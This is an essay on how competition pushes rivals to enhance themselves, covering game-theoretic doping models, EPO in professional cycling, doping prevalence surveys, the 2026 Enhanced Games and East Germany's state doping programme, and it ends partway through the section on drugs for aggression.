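# How competition pushes rivals to alter their own emotions and thinking

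## How rivalry can push people to change themselves

People who compete for a prize that only some of them can win sometimes alter their own bodies, moods or ways of thinking to improve their chances. Cyclists inject hormones, musicians take drugs that calm them before a performance, and students take stimulants to study. Once some rivals do this, the others may feel they have to follow, even if everyone ends up worse off. Economists and philosophers have worked out this logic mostly for sport. A larger question is how far it applies to people who run companies, governments and armies, such as whether an executive, official or commander would try to shed hesitation, empathy or caution to keep up with a rival who controlled powerful artificial intelligence (AI).

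An *enhancement* is a drug or other intervention that a healthy person uses to perform better, rather than to treat an illness. Farah, Illes and colleagues (2004), in *Neurocognitive Enhancement*, made the same distinction for drugs that act on the mind. Erler (2020), in *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism*, applies the idea to "affective dispositions" (a person's settled tendencies to feel certain emotions) as well as to mental abilities, and includes drugs that only keep fatigue from reducing performance.

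*Restraining traits* are hesitation, empathy and risk aversion when they keep a person from doing something that might win. Risk aversion is a preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same average payoff, such as a sure 5 over a coin toss for 10 or nothing. Hesitation also stops people from blundering, so a commander without it may be defeated sooner. A *principal* is the person or body whose instructions a human agent or an AI system carries out, such as a lawyer's client.

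*Direct pressure* is an order, threat or rule that makes someone take an enhancement, such as a job advertisement that requires willingness to use a drug. *Indirect pressure* comes only from rivals' use, or believed use, of an enhancement. Farah and colleagues point out that competing against enhanced co-workers is itself an incentive. In one of Erler's examples, an employer has no view on drugs and simply hires the most productive applicants, but the applicants still feel pressure. Erler also considers what happens to people who refuse. Someone who can move to another decent job is under much weaker pressure than someone with no acceptable alternative. A cyclist has the option of leaving the sport, which a government facing a hostile neighbour does not.

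### The doping dilemma

A *doping dilemma* is a contest in which each rival gains by enhancing themselves, whether or not the others do, though all would be better off if none did. It is a case of the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Haugen (2023), in *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, credits Breivik with first describing doping this way in a 1987 paper.

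Two equally good rivals compete for a prize worth V = 10. If neither takes drugs, each wins half the time and can expect 5. Suppose a drug makes its user certain to beat a clean rival, but its price, side effects and the guilt of using it together take away c = 3. If only one rival takes it, that rival wins the prize and is left with 7, while the other gets nothing. If both take it, they are equal again and each can expect 5 − 3 = 2.

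| One rival's average payoff | Other stays clean | Other takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Stays clean | 5 | 0 |
| Takes the drug | 7 | 2 |

Taking the drug adds 2 to a rival's payoff whatever the other does, so both take it and both finish with 2, when they could have had 5 by staying clean. The gain of 2 is V/2 − c, and the dilemma exists as long as that number is positive. Haugen states the same condition as a prize worth more than twice the expected cost. When one rival takes the drug, the other still gains only 2 by taking it, but the value of staying clean falls from 5 to 0. A rival under indirect pressure feels that loss.

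Chwang's *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned* gives the same ranking without numbers. An athlete would most like to be the only one allowed to dope, then prefer a ban for everyone, then permission for everyone, and would least like to be the only one who must abstain. Chwang calls the result a positional treadmill, in which competitors spend resources and nobody moves ahead. Ice hockey players had the same problem without drugs. Playing without a helmet may have given a slight edge, so fiercely competitive players did so until the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979.

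Few drugs guarantee victory. Let w be the user's chance of beating a clean rival. Against a clean rival, a user expects wV − c, and staying clean yields V/2. Taking the drug therefore pays only if

w > 1/2 + c/V

which is 0.8 with these numbers. Against a rival who has already taken it, staying clean yields (1 − w)V and taking it yields V/2 − c, and the comparison rearranges into the same rule. At w = 0.7 a lone user expects 4 where a clean player would expect 5, so neither rival starts. At w = 0.9 the user expects 6, and both do. Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, derives the general version: doping pays when the gain in the chance of winning exceeds the cost divided by the prize.

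A larger prize can make even a barely useful drug worth taking. If the prize, V, rises to 100 and the cost stays at 3, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.53. Haugen thinks this is why the dilemma is common in elite sport and rarer in ordinary business, where well-functioning competition keeps profits low and few investments return more than 100%. That is a fair point about a firm selling bread, but it is much less reassuring about contests for control of a market or a territory, where the winner takes most of what is at stake.

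### Believed advantage and measured advantage

Rivals decide whether to take a drug based on their belief about w, the chance that a user beats a non-user, so a useless drug can spread. Suppose the true w is 0.5 (the drug does nothing) but both rivals believe it is 0.9. Both take it, which lowers each one's payoff by 3, and each still wins half the time. They can't tell from their results that the drug is useless, because two users of a drug that worked would also split the wins.

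Erler makes the same point about students, arguing that if enough of them wrongly believed that stimulants raise grades, the pressure to use the drugs would be real. According to *tDCS for Memory Enhancement*, social pressure to use tDCS (a weak electric current passed through the scalp to stimulate the brain) would depend on how many people seem to use and accept it, and not necessarily on whether it works.

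Some evidence from sport suggests that belief in performance-enhancing drugs exceeds the proof that they work. Heuberger and Cohen (2018), in *Review of WADA Prohibited Substances*, examined the 23 classes of substance that the World Anti-Doping Agency then banned. Only five had good trial evidence of improving actual sports performance, from 11 studies with 266 participants in total. Six classes had evidence of no benefit. Another 11 had no well-designed studies, so whether they work remains an open question, particularly as researchers can hardly give banned drugs to elite athletes.

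Researchers use experiments to try to separate a drug's real advantage from the advantage people believe it gives. In a *placebo-controlled* trial, they compare the drug with an inert look-alike, so that belief acts equally on both sides. The strongest trials are also double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the people who measure them know who got which. In a *crossover* trial, every participant gets both treatments in random order, usually with a "washout" gap so that the first one wears off. Each person serves as their own control, and a crossover trial can in theory match the precision of an ordinary two-group trial using half as many participants, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. Its main weakness is carryover, because a drug that lingers into the placebo period makes the placebo look effective. The *effect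 size*, usually written d, is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual results scatter around their average.

In *Belief That Caffeine Ingestion Improves Performance in a 6-Minute Time Trial Test*, Valero, González-Mohíno and Salinero (2024) had thirteen recreational runners run for six minutes on two occasions a week apart, once after taking a placebo they believed was caffeine and once after taking nothing. They averaged 1,668 metres with the placebo and 1,642 without. Dividing this 26-metre difference by the standard deviation between runners, about 149 metres, gives an effect size (d) of roughly 0.17, which is small. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the runners' individual changes gives about 0.7, so an effect size means little until one knows what the researchers divided by. The placebo effect is not dependable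 either. In *Caffeine Expectancy Does Not Affect Interval Running Performance*, Valero, González-Mohíno and colleagues (2026) gave runners a fake caffeine capsule before repeated 1,000-metre runs and found no benefit.

The measured effect of erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, can depend on the comparison used. In *Haemoglobin Mass and Running Time Trial Performance after Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Administration*, trained men ran about 6% faster than their own baseline after a course of EPO and were still about 3% faster four weeks later. Heuberger and Cohen describe a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial in trained cyclists, in which EPO raised maximum oxygen uptake by 5% but improved neither a time trial nor an uphill road race. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the sports differ. But the cycling trial could rule out the effect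 of athletes' belief in the drug, which a comparison with baseline cannot do.

### What a test has to do

Return to the drug that always beats a clean rival, and add a test that catches a user with probability p and a penalty F. A user now expects to lose pF on top of the cost. The lone user's payoff falls to 7 − pF and each joint user's to 2 − pF, and taking the drug stops paying once

pF > V/2 − c

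which is 2 here. A penalty of 4 is enough if the test catches more than half of all users. A test that catches one user in ten needs a penalty above 20, twice the value of the prize.

A test below that threshold harms both rivals. With pF = 1, both still take the drug, and each ends up with 1 instead of 2. Haugen (2004) warned in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* that anti-doping work with little or no effect can leave athletes worse off.

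Tests also make mistakes, and Berentsen notes that when testers lower the permitted level of a substance, they catch more users but also accuse more clean athletes. If a clean athlete faces the same penalty with probability q, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q)F > 2, so a test that accuses clean athletes nearly as often as users deters only if the penalty is very large. Sport usually takes the prize away from a caught user as well. If the whole prize goes to a clean rival, a detection chance above 0.2 deters without any further penalty.

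In the Scientific American article *The Doping Game*, Brown (2008) assigned invented but plausible money values to professional cycling. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, a rider who doped against clean opponents could expect $8.9 million, and a rider who stayed clean could expect $1 million. With a 90% chance of detection and a $5 million penalty, the doper could expect to lose $3.5 million. Detection rates rarely get near 90%, although frozen samples help. Schneier (2012) observes in *Lance Armstrong and the Prisoners' Dilemma of Doping in Professional Sports* that a user cannot know what tests laboratories will run on an old sample years later. When testers can choose whether to test, the usual models predict an intermediate level of doping, according to Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016).

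All of this requires someone with the authority to test and punish. Chwang considers doping a trivial problem compared with pollution because leagues govern their athletes. No similar body governs rival heads of government.

### When the dilemma weakens

Berentsen shows that the pure dilemma requires rivals with equal prospects. Suppose the prize, the cost and the drug that always beats a clean rival stay the same, but a favourite wins 80% of clean contests. The favourite has no reason to dope first, because doping yields 7 and staying clean yields 8. The underdog does, because doping raises its expected payoff from 2 to 7. If the underdog dopes, the favourite should dope too, and expect 5 instead of 0. But then the underdog should stop, because against a doped favourite it expects to win 2 and pays 3 for the drug. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium each dopes only some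 of the time. Berentsen's formulas have the favourite doping five times in six and the underdog once in six, with both worse off than in a clean contest. If the favourite would win 95% of clean contests, the drug's availability lowers its chance of winning to about 90%.

Indirect pressure works differently between a favourite and an underdog than between equals. The favourite dopes only from fear that the underdog will, so a rumour that the underdog is doping could be enough to lead the favourite to dope. A company or state that leads its rivals may be in a similar position.

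Moral scruples can also change whether rivals dope. *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) adds norms of fair play to the game. Suppose that a winner who uses a drug to beat a clean rival loses a further 3 to guilt. The lone user's payoff falls from 7 to 4, less than the 5 from a clean contest, so two rivals who trust each other both stay clean. Two who don't trust each other still both dope, because against a doped rival, doping yields 2 and staying clean yields 0. Eber argues that they need a reliable way to coordinate. Empathy and conscience supply the guilt in this example, so a rival who gets rid of them also makes the clean outcome impossible for the other side.

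*The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extends the doping game to multiple competitors. In this version, some may dope while others stay clean, depending on how prizes are distributed from first place to last.

The most serious objection is that many contests are not purely about rank. Chwang grants that listeners care how well a musician plays, not only whether she outplays others. If a drug burdens its user by c but also gives a benefit b apart from any victory, the net burden is c − b, and once b exceeds c everyone may gain from universal use. Erler relies on a benefit of this kind to argue that indirect pressure to enhance is no worse in itself than the pressure to own a computer or a mobile phone, though he makes exceptions for unsafe drugs and for drugs that help people adapt to oppressive conditions. The disagreement depends on how much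 of the gain remains when everyone has it. Most of the gain from a surgeon's alertness probably would. Little of the gain from ruthlessness between rivals seems likely to, and the balance is worse where the fight also harms both sides, as in war.

### Four routes to bolder or colder rivals

A contest can fill up with bolder or colder competitors in four ways, and the doping dilemma describes only the first of them directly.

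The games above are cases of *free choice*, in which a person weighs the prize, the drawbacks and the rival, and takes the enhancement. Indirect pressure may strongly influence the choice, but nobody orders it. The person may also not get the change they expected. According to *Neuroethical issues in cognitive enhancement* (2019), modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improves the recognition of other people's emotions, which is unlikely to help someone who wants to become colder.

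*Imposition* works by direct pressure. Erler reports that US military pilots who refuse amphetamines can lose the chance to fly combat missions, which may damage their careers. At the extreme, someone in authority gives the drug by force or in secret. Free choice can also turn into imposition. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes how voluntary use might first increase competitive pressure on everyone else and then weaken the customs against enhancement, until a government that sees the productivity gains feels free to make enhancement compulsory.

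*Selection* changes who competes without changing any individual. If a firm has 100 managers, half bold and half cautious, and promotes 40% of the bold and 10% of the cautious, 20 of the 25 promoted are bold. An observer who compared them with the rest might conclude that power or pressure had made them bolder, even though nobody had changed. Only following the same individuals over time can distinguish selection from personal change. In practice, selection and free choice reinforce each other. Brown calculates that a clean rider in a doped field has a 50% chance of being cut from the team, and the fear of being cut is a reason to dope.

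*Delegation* means giving a decision to another person or to an AI system. A chief executive who cannot bear to close a factory can hire someone who can. The executive keeps every trait that restrains them, but those traits have less influence on the decision. Some influence remains because the executive still has to choose the agent and give the instructions, and may hesitate at either point. Erler thinks automation may remove the pressure on ordinary workers to enhance themselves where machines replace them altogether, but may make enhancement more appealing to those who stay on, as a way of keeping up with the machines.

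## Doping in elite sport, from professional cycling to the 2026 Enhanced Games

### EPO in professional cycling

EPO became available as a manufactured drug in the 1980s, when doctors began giving it to anaemic patients with kidney disease. It increases the number of red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles, so cyclists, distance runners and cross-country skiers began taking it too. Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* that too many red cells thicken the blood, which can raise blood pressure and cause clots, and that dehydration and intense exercise add to the risk.

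Sports authorities banned EPO in the early 1990s, but Schneier notes that laboratories still had no good urine test for it in 1999. Riders were so unlikely to be caught that they had little to fear from even a severe penalty, and Schneier describes EPO use in cycling as rampant.

The best-documented case is the US Postal Service team and its leader, Lance Armstrong. In August 2012 the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) announced that it had banned Armstrong for life and disqualified all his results since 1 August 1998 (*Lance Armstrong Receives Lifetime Ban and Disqualification of Competitive Results*, 2012). The evidence USADA released that October ran to more than 1,000 pages and included sworn testimony from 26 people, 15 of them riders. According to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *USADA's Reasoned Decision against Lance Armstrong*, Armstrong supplied EPO and testosterone to his team-mates,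 and six riders were suspended.

Riders on the team faced direct pressure to dope. The Science of Sport's *USADA Reasoned Decision* (2012) quotes USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, who called the scheme a system designed to "groom and pressure athletes" into taking drugs. Riders also faced indirect pressure, because refusing the team's drugs would not have stopped riders on other teams from doping. A headline in Cycling Weekly's *USADA's Armstrong doping report in brief* quotes a former team-mate, Michael Barry, saying that doping had become "an epidemic problem".

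It is harder to tell from these confessions what happened to riders who stayed clean. The cycling site INRNG (2012) reported that by October 2012 every American who had ridden the Tour de France for the team between 1999 and 2005 had confessed, except Armstrong and Kevin Livingston. But that list covers only riders the team picked for its most important race, so it would leave out anyone who refused drugs and then lost a place or left the sport. The confessions fit equally well with clean riders giving in and with the team keeping only riders willing to dope. Brown's estimate that a clean rider in a doped field had an even chance of losing his place is an assumption about the second process, and the confessions can't confirm it. Riders who have admitted doping also have a reason to stress the pressure they were under, since it makes them look less guilty.

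### Estimating how many athletes dope

Asking athletes directly gives low estimates of doping. For *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) anonymously surveyed American Olympic, Paralympic and other elite athletes online in 2020. Of 1,398 respondents, between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using something on the banned list in the past year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. The most common was cannabis around the time of a competition, which 4.2% reported, while only 1.1% reported anabolic agents such as steroids.

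Some athletes probably lie about doping even in anonymous surveys. A *randomised-response* survey gives them less reason to, because a chance device decides which question each person answers and only that person knows the result. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) used this method with 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

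Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. A "yes" alone therefore did not show whether the athlete had doped.

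The researchers can still estimate the overall doping rate. Suppose 300 athletes take part. About 100 of them get the birthday question, and about 50 of those say yes. If the survey collects 130 yeses, about 80 came from the 200 athletes who got the doping question, which puts the doping rate at about 40%. The random answers that protect athletes' privacy also make the margin of error about 50% wider than a direct question would.

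The survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Laboratories found doping agents in 0.5% and 3.6% of the tests at the two events, according to the University of Tübingen. After checking how careless or dishonest answers could affect the results, the researchers settled on minimum estimates of 30% and 45%.

A second method tried at the same events gave much lower numbers. In a *single sample count*, athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and report only how many are true. Each birthday statement is true about half the time, so a group without dopers should average 2, and each doper adds one to the group's total. An average of 2.2 would mean that 20% had doped. At the World Championships the average was 1.8, which would mean an impossible doping rate of −20%. In *Hidden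 figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) suggested that some athletes, about 32% at the World Championships, had ignored the instructions and picked a low number. After adjusting for this, they estimated doping rates of 21.2% and 10.6%.

| Measure | World Championships, 2011 | Pan-Arab Games, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Randomised response | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Single sample count | 21.2% | 10.6% |

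Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that athletes had to count in their heads and probably lost track of some true statements. A model that allows for this gives at least 36.7% and 39.9% from the same answers. It fits the Pan-Arab data better than the Petróczi model, but the World Championships data worse. Their stronger argument comes from a control question about dietary supplements. The single sample count found that 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games took them, whereas randomised response found about 70%, in line with other studies of elite athletes.

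That argument doesn't settle the matter, because the counting method doesn't always produce figures that are too low. Petróczi and colleagues describe a later study in which the two methods gave similar figures for supplements said to boost hormones (62.6% and 59.4%) but very different figures for doping (12.8% and 55.4%). The true rate in 2011 therefore remains uncertain, and neither survey measures doping today. Even the lower estimates are well above the rate of positive tests.

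The same later study asked participants how many people in their own network doped. They knew of doping by 3.9% of the network and suspected it in 21.4%. Indirect pressure depends on how common athletes believe doping is, so the suspected figure is the one that reflects the pressure on a clean athlete to dope.

### Tests as a brake

Anti-doping laboratories analysed 297,965 samples in 2024, up from 288,865 the year before, according to the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Hírlap (*WADA*, 2025). The share with a banned substance was 0.78%, down from 0.80% in 2023, according to the French anti-doping agency AFLD (*Activity Report 2025*, 2026). A low rate can mean either that testing deters athletes or that they know how to pass. The rate also depends on whom the testers choose. India's agency found 260 positives in 7,113 samples, or 3.7%.

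The 2011 surveys allow a rough estimate of how strongly testing deterred doping. If 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships had doped that year and 0.5% of tests were positive, one test caught about one user in 87. Ten such tests, if each had an independent chance of success, would catch about 11% of users. In the earlier example, with a prize worth 10 and a drug that costs its user 3, the penalty would have to exceed about 18 to deter anyone. With the lower estimate of 21.2%, ten tests would catch about a fifth of users, and a penalty of about 9.4 would be enough. Both calculations overstate how many users repeated tests catch, because an athlete who has learned to pass one test will probably pass the next. They also leave out investigations and blood monitoring.

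Testers have improved since the 1990s. Schneier gives examples of the shrinking delay between a new drug and a test for it. A longer-lasting version of EPO went on sale in 2001, and laboratories could detect it by 2003. Another version reached the market in 2007, and they could detect it about a year later. Since 2009, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has also used a biological passport, which tracks an athlete's blood values over time to find changes that training would not explain. This helps catch athletes who take very small doses, or drugs that leave the body quickly. But Chlebowska and colleagues point out that the passport cannot identify the substance, so it supplements laboratory tests without replacing them.

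Armstrong's case depended heavily on witnesses. Schneier reports that a laboratory found traces of EPO in his frozen 1999 urine in 2005, but that he was later cleared because of the laboratory's sloppy procedures. The sworn testimony came seven years after the test. Detection through witnesses gets stronger as doping becomes better organised, since a team that supplies drugs to its riders also creates people who can describe it. But it is slow, and a rider deciding whether to dope may care little about a penalty 14 years away.

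Anti-doping enforcement also needs money and government consent. Carveth (2026) reports in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that the United States has withheld $11.4 million in dues from WADA since 2023, and that the agency's risk committee now considers its finances its biggest risk.

### Contests with many prizes

The two-player game has a single winner, but a race usually pays several places. Haugen and colleagues modelled races among any number of equally good athletes, assuming that every doped athlete beats every clean one. Doped athletes then take the top places and clean athletes the rest, with the order within each group random.

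If three athletes compete for 15 in prize money, and the prizes fall in equal steps of 10, 5 and 0, each expects 5 when all are clean. The first to dope is certain of 10, a gain of 5. Once one athlete is doping, a clean rival expects 2.5 (the average of 5 and 0) but would expect 7.5 by doping, again a gain of 5. Once two are doping, the third also gains 5 by doping, going from a certain 0 to an average of 5. The table gives the gain for this prize list and two others.

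| Prizes for 1st, 2nd and 3rd | Gain from doping if no rival dopes | Gain if one rival dopes | Gain if both rivals dope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 15, 0, 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 8, 7, 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the steps are equal, an athlete's gain from doping does not depend on what the others do. Everyone dopes if the expected cost is below 5, and nobody does if it is above 5. Haugen and colleagues prove this all-or-nothing result for any number of athletes.

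When the winner takes everything, each additional athlete who dopes gains less from it than the one before. Suppose three athletes compete for a prize of 15 and doping has an expected cost of 6. The first two have reason to dope, but the third does not, because a third of the prize is worth less than the cost. Athletes with the same morals and ability can therefore make different choices. This happens over a wider range of costs in larger fields. With 100 athletes and the same prize, the first to dope gains 14.85 and the hundredth gains only 0.15. At a cost of 2, seven would dope, and the other 93 would stay clean and expect to win nothing.

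The third prize list rewards the top two almost equally and punishes the last athlete, so the gain from doping grows as more rivals dope. At a cost of 3.5, nobody wants to go first, since a lone user would end up with 4.5 instead of the 5 available in a clean race. But if one athlete dopes, or the others merely believe it, a second gains by following, and then so does the third. Once all three are doping, none wants to stop. A cycling team that drops its weakest riders may create the same kind of contest among its members, with the fear of coming last mattering more than the hope of winning.

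Haugen and colleagues warn against drawing simple rules for sport from these results. Equal steps between prizes would make doping easier to predict, but steeper prizes make athletes try harder, which is what spectators pay to see. Their model also treats all athletes as equally able, includes only one drug and leaves out the fact that clean athletes move up when someone is caught.

### Whether training is any different

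Haugen argues that hard training works the same way as doping. Suppose the two rivals from the earlier example choose how hard to train instead of whether to take a drug, and the loss of 3 stands for exhaustion and time away from their families. If the one who trains harder always wins, the payoffs are the same as before, yet almost nobody wants to ban training. So the game's structure alone cannot explain what is wrong with doping.

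The difference between doping and training is clearer when rivals keep trying to outdo each other. A cyclist who trains too much gets slower, which gives everyone a reason to stop, but one who takes too much EPO may keep getting faster until a clot forms. Danger alone is a weaker distinction, because training also injures people, and a small dose of EPO under medical supervision might be safer than some sports.

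Training also has benefits that remain when everyone does it. It builds skill as well as strength, and spectators like to see effort. If those benefits outweigh the burden of training, everyone is better off when everyone trains hard. EPO offers less once everyone takes it. Spectators could hardly tell a race between doped cyclists from one between clean cyclists, and the riders would still face the health risk.

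Doping is secret and against the rules because it is banned, so neither fact can justify the ban. Haugen and colleagues point out that athletes who hide their drug use may take further drugs to mask it, which adds to the risk of side effects. Some of the harm of doping therefore comes from the ban. Still, laboratories can test for EPO, whereas a limit on training would be almost impossible to enforce because no test can count the hours someone has trained.

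Doping differs from training in how much harm an escalating contest does and how much of the benefit remains when everyone joins in. Both are matters of degree, so a safe drug with lasting benefits would be closer to training than to EPO. Shortly before WADA's creation, Juan Antonio Samaranch, then president of the International Olympic Committee, suggested that sport should allow doping as long as it was safe. The public reacted fiercely, and the authorities tightened the rules instead.

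### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026 a company called Enhanced put a version of Samaranch's idea into practice at a competition in Las Vegas, where swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters could take drugs that WADA bans. Dowling and Thurston (2026), in *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas*, put the total prize money at $25 million. Each winner received $250,000, with a bonus of $1 million for beating a world record.

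The organisers had predicted several records, but only one athlete beat a world-record time across the 22 events, according to a commentary from Bangor University. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev won the 50-metre freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. Three athletes who said they were drug-free also won. Fred Kerley and Tristan Evelyn won their 100-metre races, and Hunter Armstrong won the 50-metre backstroke.

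The organisers said that 38 of the 42 competitors had doped under medical supervision over eight weeks (Muller, *Enhanced Games*, 2026). A screen at the event put the share taking testosterone at 90.5%, human growth hormone at 78.6%, stimulants at 61.9% and EPO at 40.5% (Irish Examiner, *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken*, 2026). Farrant's *Inside the Enhanced Games* (2026) rounds these figures and presents them as shares of the athletes who doped. The unrounded figures match whole numbers of people only as shares of all 42 competitors (38, 33, 26 and 17). On that reading, all 38 athletes who doped took testosterone.

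Gkolomeev's time is poor evidence that the drugs work. He wore a polyurethane suit that ordinary competitions ban, and Farrant reports that such a suit is thought to improve performance by around 2%. Over 50 metres that is about 0.4 seconds, six times the margin by which he beat the record. He had also swum a comparable time at a demonstration event the year before, so the 2026 preparation may have added little. Some viewers claimed he touched the wall after the clock had stopped, but the organisers denied this.

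The shortage of records is equally poor evidence that the drugs fail. A drug that made a 10.10-second sprinter 2% faster would bring him to about 9.90, a large gain but still far from Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. Eight weeks is also a short time for drugs that work by helping athletes build muscle. And if the surveys of doping among elite athletes are even roughly right, the official records may not be drug-free either.

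The three wins by clean athletes are less impressive than they look. If the organisers' count is correct, only four competitors were drug-free and three of them won, but the athletes chose for themselves whether to dope. Some of the strongest may have stayed clean because they expected to win anyway. Kerley, an Olympic medallist, won in 9.97 seconds, much slower than his best of 9.76, in a race interrupted four times by false starts and an untied shoe. A fair test would have randomly assigned similar athletes to the drugs or a placebo and compared each athlete's results with their earlier ones.

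The Enhanced Games are better evidence about believed advantage than about actual advantage. Nearly all the competitors took several risky drugs at once, although the size of the benefit was unknown. Farrant quotes Kagan Ducker, an exercise scientist at Curtin University, who says researchers do not truly know what many banned drugs do for performance. Money may also have motivated the athletes, since the sums were large and Ben Proud, a British swimmer, said joining felt like getting "a lottery ticket". The organiser had a reason to encourage belief in the drugs, because it sells many of them to the public. Dowling and Thurston, who attended, thought the event worked mainly as marketing, with a crowd made up largely of influencers and potential investors. The company's shares lost nearly half their value within days, according to Bangor University's commentary, although the results had shown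 almost nothing about whether the drugs work.

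## State doping programmes in East Germany and Russia

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), gave drugs to thousands of athletes, some of them children. Most had little say, unlike the competitors in Las Vegas, who knew they were taking drugs and had agreed to it.

### The decision of 1974

Sport mattered to East Germany because the country was small and diplomatically isolated, with a richer rival in West Germany. In March 1951 the ruling Socialist Unity Party resolved to promote elite sport and beat West German records, according to Krüger's *Algo más que dopaje* (2008). Male athletes were taking anabolic steroids, synthetic relatives of testosterone that build muscle, by 1966, and women by 1968. They usually took Oral-Turinabol, a tablet made by the state-owned firm Jenapharm.

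*Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) gives the fullest account of the East German programme. Franke and Berendonk campaigned against doping, but they worked from the programme's own papers, including secret doctoral theses and doctors' reports to the Stasi, the secret police. They write that by 1974 a country had to use steroids to stay competitive as long as even a few of its rivals did. States therefore faced the same doping dilemma as athletes. But East Germany had publicly denied using such drugs, and organisers had announced steroid tests for that year's European championships in Rome.

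On 23 October 1974 a commission of the party's Central Committee approved a secret nine-page decision. It made drugs part of normal training, put the Sports Medical Service in charge of distributing them, and ordered research into new substances and ways to avoid detection. Officials apparently destroyed the commission's copies, but a copy the Stasi had made a few days earlier survived. Strictly, State Plan 14.25 was the research programme that followed, but many writers now use the name for the whole system.

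Manfred Höppner, deputy director of the Sports Medical Service, ran East Germany's doping system under Manfred Ewald, the country's top sports official. In weightlifting, coaches and the team doctor chose the athletes, and the doctor sent a written plan to Höppner's office. His office informed district doctors, who informed club doctors, who gave each week's tablets to the coach. The Stasi had more than 1,000 informants in sport to protect the secret. Höppner was one of them, and his reports recorded much of what historians now know.

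More than 2,000 East German athletes a year received drugs. Baltic Worlds' *Doping in East German Football since the mid-1960s* (2012) estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 officials, doctors, coaches and secretaries took part. The total number of athletes doped over the whole period is less certain. Gymnastics History's *You Don't Treat Children Like That* gives roughly 10,000, and the journalist Spijkerman gives some 15,000 in *How East and West Germany abused and drained their athletes*.

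### What children were told

Swimmers began taking steroids at about 14, sometimes earlier. Franke and Berendonk report that coaches called the tablets vitamins, watched the children swallow them and forbade them to take any home or tell their parents. *Sportgeschichte vor Gericht* (Braun and Wiese, 2024) uses the records of later criminal trials to show that doctors and officials had instructions to lie to parents who asked. News of the doping still spread over the years, and more and more parents kept their children out of elite sport.

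Some gymnasts were younger still. Doctors gave injured children a treatment called the Kaiser scheme, which included Oral-Turinabol and was supposed to help bones and cartilage develop. The treatment could also close the growth plates early and keep a child small, an advantage in gymnastics. Gymnastics History describes a ten-year-old girl who received 5 milligrams of Oral-Turinabol a day for three months. Doctors who used the scheme maintain that it was accepted medicine, but historian Giselher Spitzer concludes that they either designed it for continuous doping or misused it for that purpose.

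Athletes who worked out what the tablets were could not easily stop. Höppner described a teenage world-record holder who had grown so much body hair that she had to shave. Her club and school threatened to expel her if she gave up sprinting, but Höppner took pity on her and arranged for her to stop and still finish school. A year later, another girl noticed that her voice had deepened, but officials refused to let her stop. She fled to the West with some of her "vitamin pills", which a West German laboratory identified as Oral-Turinabol.

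### Gains and injuries

In 1977 Höppner told the Stasi that, within four years, steroids could add 2.5 to 4 metres to men's shot-put throws and 4.5 to 5 metres to women's, and cut women's 400-metre times by 4 to 5 seconds. These figures exaggerate the drugs' effect because they include all the improvement young athletes made through four years of training.

Comparing the same athlete on and off the drug gives better evidence. One woman had trained for almost 14 years before she first took Oral-Turinabol in 1968. After 11 weeks on 10 milligrams a day, she was putting the shot about two metres further. The next year she could not reach 18 metres without the drug, but threw 20.10 metres with it. She knew when she was taking the tablets, and the 1968 course ended at the Mexico City Olympics, when she would have been at peak fitness anyway. Still, two metres is a large gain to attribute to expectation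 and timing. Women's throwing results also fell worldwide after out-of-competition testing began in 1989. The longest women's javelin throw of 1996 was more than 10 metres short of the 1988 record.

The same doctors recorded how the drugs harmed athletes. A secret thesis on 365 athletes, mostly jumpers, found muscle tightness in about 65% and liver damage in no more than 1%. Other reports describe irreversible voice changes in women, ovarian cysts, and 12 weightlifters who needed surgery to remove breast tissue. When an athlete became pregnant while on steroids, officials ordered an abortion because the drugs could harm the fetus. In 1977 a shot-putter fell into a coma from liver failure. After his wife, a pharmacist, reported the cause, officials confiscated his medical records and kept him in a closed hospital for almost a year.

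### Drugs for aggression and nerves

The researchers also tried to change how athletes felt. From 1979 they gave female gymnasts mestanolone, a steroid not approved for human use, partly because they thought it made athletes more aggressive without adding much weight. At a meeting in 1981, scientists agreed to develop a testosterone nasal spray, partly for events where aggression was an advantage.

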